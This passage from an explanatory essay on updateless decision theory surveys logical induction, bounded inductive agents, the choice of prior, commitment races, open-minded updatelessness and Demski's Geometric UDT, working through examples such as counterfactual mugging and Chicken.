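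The third problem is how to pay for bets on very long sentences. Suppose a trader starts with $1 and leaves half of its remaining money on every floor. By floor 20 it has less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to spend, and a more patient trader that carries more money up can set foolish prices there. A trader with good judgement could carry its money much higher, but it would then wait so long for its winnings that it could rarely bet.

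Appel is nearly certain that, for any constant c, a market can eventually price sentences of length up to cn well on day n, and thinks the same holds for lengths up to any fixed power of n. The market's early beliefs about sentences beyond some length will be garbage. The agent must therefore arrange for its decisions in the very distant future to have little influence on its earliest selves, so that it can ignore what those selves would have wanted. Appel planned ten posts, with the full algorithm in the eighth, but the index for *UDT1.01* lists only five.

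### Testing promises about choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops beliefs about sentences and instead considers an agent that faces a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an available option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The theory compares the agent with a set of *hypotheses*, for example all sufficiently fast programs. Each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward every round.

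A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two requirements:

- In the long run, its estimates don't exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have a reason to reject it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and in those tests the total shortfall between promises and rewards must grow without limit.

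In the repeated five-and-ten problem, this rules out the agent that takes the $5 forever. The $10 counts as a reward of 1 and the $5 as a reward of 0.5. An agent that always took the $5 and accurately estimated its reward at 0.5 would keep rejecting the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1". Because that hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent would have to test it, and every test would yield the predicted reward. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to 1, which it can justify only by taking the $10. The agent with a logical inductor was not forced to test the $10.

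The agent can also learn to bet on mathematics without holding beliefs about it. Suppose each round offers a choice between a distant binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1, and a known amount x. A hypothesis that recommends x and promises x always earns what it promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. If the agent can't predict the digits, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 earns more than it promises on average, and so does one that promises 0.499. The estimate must therefore approach at least 0.5. To earn as much as it estimates, the agent has to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and take x when it is above 0.5.

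Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. In each round, the hypothesis that promises the highest reward wins, pays that amount from its wealth and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can promise more than it has, so those that promise too much run out of money. Each hypothesis also receives an allowance. The total allowance paid per round shrinks towards zero, but every hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so it can always bid again eventually. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests.

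The theory allows for environments that predict the agent. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all mathematical facts and always took the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it chose, the other would be better. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, because B gives 0 whenever the agent chooses it. In Newcomb's problem it learns to take one box, as evidential decision theory also recommends.

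The theory isn't updateless, however, because the agent seeks the highest reward in the current round after seeing its options. Suppose that in each round Omega asks for $10, and rewards are scaled so that refusing earns 1 and paying earns 0. The hypothesis "refuse and expect 1" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent learns to refuse. The $100 arrives after tails, when the agent has no choice to make, so it never counts as a reward for paying.

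The result changes if the agent must choose between "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked" before each toss. The first policy earns $45 on average and the second earns nothing, so the agent learns to pay. It also learns to pay when the coin is replaced by digits of π that neither the agent nor its hypotheses can predict in time. So a designer can get updateless behaviour by offering policies as options, but must then decide which policies to offer and how early the agent must choose, just as in policy selection.

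The theory also does not solve the coordination problem in the button game. Two boundedly rational inductive agents can settle on almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee by itself. They can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which is an attractive result because they care only about the current round and so can't be responding to threats of future punishment. But they can also settle on both pressing red for $5 when they could both press green for $10.

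The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the agent has to keep testing promises, which might mean taking a disastrous action. It lacks most of the information a logical inductor provides, because its estimates don't have to be consistent with one another as probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could require this consistency. They conjecture that one of their agents could be built by combining a logical inductor with pseudorandom choices, though they don't think rationality should require an agent to randomise.

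### When UDT can do without logical induction

Proof-based agents and agents with reflective oracles manage without a logical inductor, so the idea of choosing by the prior doesn't depend on one.

A real agent must often act before it finds a proof, so a limited agent needs some way to handle unproved claims if it is going to use UDT. Levine presents logical induction as "one answer" to that need, which seems right. Logical induction has unusually strong theorems behind it, but they are about learning over time, and UDT needs a good starting point.

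If only ordinary facts are uncertain, UDT needs only a prior over those facts and a value for each policy. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* gives the Ultimatum Game as one example. One player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything.

Suppose the sum is $10, offers are in whole dollars, and the proposer predicts the responder perfectly and offers the least it will accept. A responder that updates on the offer accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing, so it gets $1. An updateless responder compares its possible minimums in advance. Refusing anything below $9 earns it $9, because the proposer would rather keep $1 than nothing. This calculation involves no market in sentences, and the agent would make the same choice if it knew every mathematical truth.

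It works because there are only a few policies to compare. But the agent with ten one-bit steps can't finish calculating which policy has the highest expected utility, even if its designer gives it an exact prior over every ordinary fact. It has to guess or estimate the answer, so it is still uncertain about mathematics. Its designer must also decide which mathematical truths the prior should already contain, which *Coherent Care* counts among the main philosophical problems for anyone who accepts UDT.

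## Which prior the agent should keep

A designer who has decided which mathematical truths belong in the prior must also decide which ordinary facts do. UDT doesn't specify which moment's beliefs the agent should keep as its prior. The moment could be before the agent existed, when it was created, or when it adopts UDT.

### Possible starting points

Cole Wyeth, who studies universal agents such as AIXI, asked many updateless decision theorists at a conference which prior the agent should keep and found that they disagreed. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth, 2025) describes the strongest and perhaps original view, which is that the agent should judge from as early a point as possible, even before it existed, because someone may have examined its code before deciding whether to build it. The creator who runs only agents that will plant flowers is an example.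 But an agent that judges from before its own existence can't use anything it knows about the universe, except perhaps what pure reasoning can establish.

If the prior dates from the agent's creation or shortly afterwards, it can include basic facts about the world. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, use a third starting point, "time 0", which is the moment from whose perspective the agent decides to become updateless. An agent that has run for years on another theory would know a great deal by then.

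The choice can reverse the advice in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega tosses its coin on Monday, announces heads on Tuesday, and asks for $10 on Wednesday. Three agents all follow UDT 1.1 but start from different days:

| Starting point | Probability of heads | Value of paying | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, before the toss | 1/2 | $45 | pay |
| Monday night, before the announcement | 1/2 | $45 | pay |
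| Tuesday night, after the announcement | 1 | −$10 | refuse |

The agent's choice depends on the information in its prior, not the date. If the designers build an agent on Wednesday and write "the coin landed heads" into its prior, it also refuses.

Dynamic consistency doesn't settle which agent is right. The agent that starts on Tuesday night has always been certain of heads, so it has never wanted to commit to paying and has no reason to rewrite itself. The argument for keeping a fixed prior therefore supports all three priors equally. An evidential agent that rewrites itself to stop updating would commit based on what it knew at the time, not on an early prior, and Wyeth sees no strong reason for it to undo the updates it had already made.

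### A coin of unknown bias

An early prior does less harm than one might expect, because an updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Demski and colleagues show when it does so, using a version of the mugging in which Omega's coin is biased. The prior assigns equal probability to every bias, and Omega lets the agent watch some tosses before the one that counts.

Suppose there are 18 demonstration tosses and all of them land heads. Averaged over the possible biases, n tosses all land heads with probability 1/(n + 1). The probability of 18 heads is therefore 1/19, the probability of 19 is 1/20, and the chance that another heads follows the first 18 is

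(1/20) / (1/19) = 19/20

The final toss lands heads, and Omega asks for $10. What the agent should do depends on how Omega decides whether to give the $100 after tails.

Omega might consider only what the agent would do after seeing the same 18 heads. Paying is then worth 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × 100 = −$4.50 to an agent that has seen them, and the best policy is to refuse after seeing them. After nine heads in a row, the chance of another is 10/11, so paying and refusing are equally good. After ten or more, the agent should refuse.

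Alternatively, Omega might give the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, counting every demonstration it might have seen before a final heads. A final heads has a prior probability of 1/2, and 18 heads followed by another has a probability of 1/20, so this demonstration accounts for a tenth of the cases. A policy that pays after it raises the chance of the prize by ten percentage points. Under the prior, the costs and gains of including payment after 18 heads in the policy are:

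| What Omega considers | Expected cost | Expected gain | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour after these 18 heads | $0.50 | $0.26 | refuse |
| Behaviour after every possible demonstration | $0.50 | $5.00 | pay |

When Omega considers every demonstration, the gain is ten times the cost whatever the agent sees. The agent should therefore always pay, as if the coin were fair.

An agent that starts after the demonstration refuses to pay in both cases. It thinks tails has only a 5% chance, so even when Omega considers every demonstration, the agent expects to lose $9.50 by paying and to gain only 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = $0.50.

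The agent acts as if it had updated on an observation when its response to that observation affects neither the probabilities of the observations nor the payoffs after other observations, as in Dai's urn example. Demski and colleagues add that these effects need only be negligible.

The demonstration meets this condition when Omega considers only behaviour after the same evidence, because paying after 18 heads then doesn't affect what happens after any other demonstration. But the final toss doesn't meet it, because paying after heads changes the payoff after tails. The agent therefore acts as if it had updated on the demonstration but not on the final toss. A bad prior does lasting harm only when the agent believes that its response to one observation affects what happens after a different one.

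### Mistakes that last forever

Dai has his own doubts about the theory. *Updateless Decision Theory* lists his September 2023 post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*.

Wyeth's first objection is that an updateless agent can stay committed forever to an early mistake. A Bayesian agent can also start with a mistaken prior, but Wyeth expects agents with reasonable priors to come to agree in practice, because they update. An updateless agent may be unable to recover like this. He thinks the problem is worse if the agent also keeps its early mathematical beliefs. He writes that he "just would not build a robot that way," since it might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics.

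For example, suppose an agent hasn't worked out at its creation whether 91 is prime, and gives each answer a probability of one half. Omega comes every week and asks for $10 because 91 is 7 × 13. If 91 had been prime, Omega would have given $100 every week to an agent that would pay when asked. If the agent keeps the beliefs it had at its creation, it pays every week for as long as it exists.

In 2024, Demski described a similar case with an ordinary coin, in which Omega returns every week with the same request about the same toss. For UDT, the choice between paying forever and refusing forever is the original choice with larger stakes. Demski suspected that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth. Some commenters didn't share this intuition. One pointed out that the case resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment.

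His other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agent's prior gives a probability of one half to living on Earth and one half to living in Lizard World, where the lizards generously reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses every counterfactual mugging on Earth. The lizards play the same role as No-mega, but here the agent can't fix the problem by learning. Even after seeing overwhelming evidence that it lives on Earth, it still refuses for the sake of a reward in a world it no longer believes in.

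A commenter replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. One might never eat apples because its prior gives a high probability to a god who rewards people after death for avoiding them. Demski agreed the point was important, but thought the problem was significantly worse for UDT. Another commenter expected lizards that reward an action to be roughly balanced by lizards that punish it. Demski doubted that everything would cancel out, but conceded that he had overstated how often a broad prior would stop an agent from learning.

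Wyeth's second objection concerns the agent's designers. Suppose they see Omega's coin land heads, then build an agent whose prior gives heads a probability of one half. The agent will pay Omega $10 of their money, though they already know they will get nothing back. If the prior covers every computable universe, the agent may make many such trades, all leaving its designers' own universe worse off. Wyeth considers this a failure to align the agent with its designers, because the agent keeps giving weight to worlds they have ruled out.

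One could reply that Omega might also have predicted what kind of agent the designers would build, and would have given them the $100 after tails only if it predicted that they would build one that pays. But this gives them a reason to build such an agent after heads only if they are updateless themselves, which is the question at issue.

### Committing from present knowledge

Wyeth's alternative is an evidential agent that chooses policies using everything it currently knows and commits itself only from then on. LessWrong users call this agent "Son of EDT", since an evidential agent would turn itself into one. It commits to paying if it hears about Omega's game on Sunday, but refuses if it first hears about the game after the coin has landed heads. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask an agent to do well only in the problems of this kind that it could anticipate.

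This makes the starting point depend on when the agent sees the value of a commitment. It also gives up one of UDT's main attractions, which is that the agent doesn't have to think of a commitment in advance.

Wyeth acknowledges problems with the alternative, an evidential agent that can edit itself freely. It might start editing itself at the moment of its creation, when it knows almost nothing, and make the same early mistakes as an updateless agent. It might also make a series of increasingly strange edits and end up with a policy nobody understands. He hopes that finding attractive edits takes a lot of mathematics, so that the agent will have learned more by the time it makes them.

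Designers could also withhold the ability to self-modify until the agent knows about as much as they do. Its design wouldn't tile during that period, but Wyeth doesn't consider this a serious problem, because an agent can't be sure of controlling its later selves anyway. He similarly advises people who are thinking of adopting UDT to start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment.

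### Commitment races

Demski's race to make the most uninformed decision is an example of a *commitment race*, in which each agent tries to commit before the others. Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness doesn't remove the problem. An updateless agent follows the policy that its prior favours, so agents with different priors may follow incompatible policies. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would end up with compatible ones. An agent could try to allow for this in its prior, but a prior can take only so much into account, and Soto thinks this is far less than the agent would need to know before committing to anything forever.

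Suppose two updateless drivers play Chicken. A driver gets 0 by going straight while the other swerves, −1 by swerving while the other goes straight, and −10 in a crash. Each driver's prior gives a 95% chance that the other will foresee a commitment to going straight and swerve. Going straight is then worth 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5. Each also believes that the other would respond to a policy of swerving by going straight, so swerving is worth −1. Both therefore go straight and crash. Each can see the other car coming, but still judges its policies by its prior.

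In a comment, Yudkowsky told Soto that he didn't recognise this picture of agents that refuse to learn or are afraid of information. He thought learning something should never harm a rational agent unless another agent perversely punishes it for learning, and the punisher would lose by doing so. Updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, because the agent can still coordinate with the selves it would have been in other circumstances, whatever it learns.

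Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent can look at any information without losing its commitments. But this doesn't help the two drivers, who crash because each made a commitment based on a mistaken belief about the other, not because they are afraid of information. Yudkowsky would have to show that sufficiently capable agents won't start with such beliefs, and Soto doubts we can rely on that.

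### Noticing a possibility too late

Macé and colleagues consider commitments that an agent makes before it has thought of some relevant possibility. The agent's prior omits that possibility entirely, rather than giving it a low probability. They call an agent *closed-minded* if it keeps to its plan after discovering the possibility. An *open-minded* agent works out which prior it should have had at time 0, given all the possibilities it can now conceive of. It then switches to the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

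In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a perfect predictor. The predictor moves first, but chooses its move by predicting how Alice will respond. With the same payoffs as before, her best plan is to always go straight, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve. The predictor drives straight at her anyway. It occurs to her only then that some predictors might be crazy and go straight whatever she does.

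Let c be the probability that Alice should have given to a crazy predictor. If she plans always to go straight, she crashes only against a crazy predictor, so the plan is worth −10c. If she plans to swerve when the other driver goes straight, every predictor goes straight, and she gets −1. She should therefore swerve if c is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have given both kinds of predictor equal probability, going straight is worth −5 and she swerves.

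She still doesn't update on what she sees. If she decides that c should have been 0.05, going straight is worth −0.5 and she keeps to her plan. But a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so the one coming towards her must be crazy, and she drives into a crash she can see is certain.

An open-minded agent can also be manipulated. Suppose Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors. A normal predictor that knows this can drive straight at her to give her the idea, so that she swerves and gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its plan only when doing so wouldn't make it exploitable, but in this game it crashes into every crazy predictor. They show that an agent can't always both avoid such manipulation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer the agent that follows that policy, even though others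 can sometimes exploit it.

Their proposal would correct a commitment that Alice made because she overlooked something. Wyeth's objection also applies to an agent that considered every possibility but gave them bad probabilities. To correct that mistake, the agent must be able to revise how it sets its prior. Macé and colleagues consider this plausible but leave it for later work.

### Learning which prior is right

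Demski took up that problem in his 2024 defence of open-minded updatelessness. He imagines designers who know exactly what humans value and are building a superintelligent agent that follows UDT. They want to give it the human prior, but have only narrowed that down to two candidates, P₁ and P₂. The agent will be able to find out which is right. If P₁ is right, an agent that keeps giving P₂ a weight of one half might cause a catastrophe. So the designers would want the agent to update on which prior is correct, even if they want it to be updateless about everything else. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they should have.

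LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* now uses that term for any approach that lets an agent revise its probabilities somewhat without fully updating on the evidence. In 2024, Demski considered a condition called *eventual learning*, which requires an agent at time t to choose using the beliefs it would have had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit.

Suppose the agent in week t uses its beliefs from week t/10, and Omega asks for payment every week over a coin that landed heads in week 1. The agent pays for nine weeks and then refuses, because in week 10 the beliefs it uses start to include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent keeps paying, since the beliefs it uses never include the latest toss. The agent therefore gets most of the benefit of being updateless without paying forever over one toss.

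But this agent isn't dynamically consistent. Under the beliefs it had before the toss, every refusal from week 10 onwards loses $45 on average, so it would have wanted to commit its later selves to paying. Demski could avoid this by keeping a fixed prior that limits how strongly distant branches can affect each other, but he would then have to explain why that limit holds in the real world. He presented eventual learning to show how UDT can fail to learn, and didn't necessarily endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

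Another compromise is *partial updatelessness*, in which an agent updates on some facts and not others. In the mugging with a biased coin, there are four possible agents, because an agent can update on the demonstration, the final toss, both or neither. Such agents form what mathematicians call a lattice when ordered by what they update on. Soto used the term in the title of his 2024 post *The lattice of partial updatelessness*.

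An agent that updates only on the demonstration loses nothing if Omega considers only behaviour after the same evidence, because the fully updateless agent acts as if it had updated too. If Omega considers every possible demonstration, the agent that updates refuses after 18 heads, which costs it $4.50 in prior expected value. Its designer therefore has to know which updates are safe. A commenter on Demski's defence argued that nobody can determine this in advance for every possible environment, and recommended studying which traps are likely in the real one. Demski replied that an agent facing many muggings could at least pay in some of them and refuse in others. That limits the agent's losses but doesn't tell it what to do in any particular mugging.

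### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski (2025) turned his defence into a definite proposal in *Geometric UDT*. In his example, a superintelligent agent must learn what humans value. Under its prior, humans are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and it will find out which within seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, since puppies are harder to make. The wrong choice is worth 0.

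The usual assumption is that each set of values concerns only the world in which humans hold it. But someone who loves puppies might also care how many puppies there would have been in the world where humans love rainbows. Alex Appel named such values "nosy neighbors". The expected utilities of the four policies are:

| Policy | Values concern one world | Values concern both worlds |
|---|---|---|
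| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make what humans turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first case UDT learns what humans value and acts on it. In the second it always makes rainbows, even after finding out that humans love puppies.

Geometric UDT changes how the agent ranks policies. The agent still chooses a whole policy in advance, but it no longer ranks policies by their average value under its original prior. Instead, it divides the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent falls back on a policy d, the one that an agent that updates would follow. It chooses

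π* = argmax_π ∏ᵢ ( E[u | Hᵢ, π] − E[u | Hᵢ, d] )

where ∏ means that the agent multiplies together the gains of all the hypotheses. This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. The agent must first discard every policy that leaves any hypothesis worse off than d, because, as a commenter noted, two losses multiplied together would look like a gain. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* points out that maximising a product is equivalent to maximising the geometric mean.

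With nosy values, the fallback is to make what humans turn out to value, which scores 100 by the rainbow hypothesis's values and 90 by the puppy hypothesis's values. Always making rainbows would score 200 and 0, so it is unacceptable by the puppy hypothesis's values. No other policy improves on the fallback by both sets of values, so the agent can keep to it and make puppies if humans love puppies.

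The policy Geometric UDT chooses is also optimal for ordinary UDT under a different prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, as opposed to the agent's "honest" one. Here the fair prior gives puppies a probability of 10/19 and rainbows 9/19. At those odds, always making rainbows, always making puppies and making what humans value are all worth about 94.7. Geometric UDT therefore replaces the weights the agent uses to compare policies, and updates only to work out the fallback.

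In counterfactual mugging, the method's answer depends on how the designer divides the prior. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, the fallback is to refuse, because an agent that updates would refuse. Paying would leave the agent $10 worse off under heads, so it refuses. If a single hypothesis contains the fair coin and both its outcomes, paying gains the agent an expected $45 under that hypothesis, so it pays. Demski suggests giving more weight to more probable hypotheses, which makes the solution depend less on the division. This wouldn't help here, because paying would still leave the agent worse off under heads. With separate hypotheses, the agent would pay only as part of a larger bargain. For example, if a second Omega offered the same game on the same coin with heads and tails reversed, paying both would gain the agent $90 under each hypothesis.

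Bargaining also fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. No policy can benefit both, so at least one gains nothing and the product of the gains is zero for every permitted policy. The agent then has no reason to choose a policy that benefits all the other hypotheses over the fallback. If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which Demski expects to be common with machine learning, any policy that improves on the fallback for some hypotheses harms others. He suggests requiring agreement only from a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include human values.

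A commenter questioned whether anything needed fixing. If both sets of values give equal weight to both worlds, the agent doesn't need to find out which world it is in, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, if an even split between rainbows and puppies is the best description of what people want. But if people have true values that they can't yet state, always making rainbows gives them nothing if they turn out to value puppies. Geometric UDT guarantees that they do at least as well by their true values as they would with an agent that updates. The commenter and Demski disagree about whether this guarantee justifies lowering expected utility, in this case from 100 to 95.
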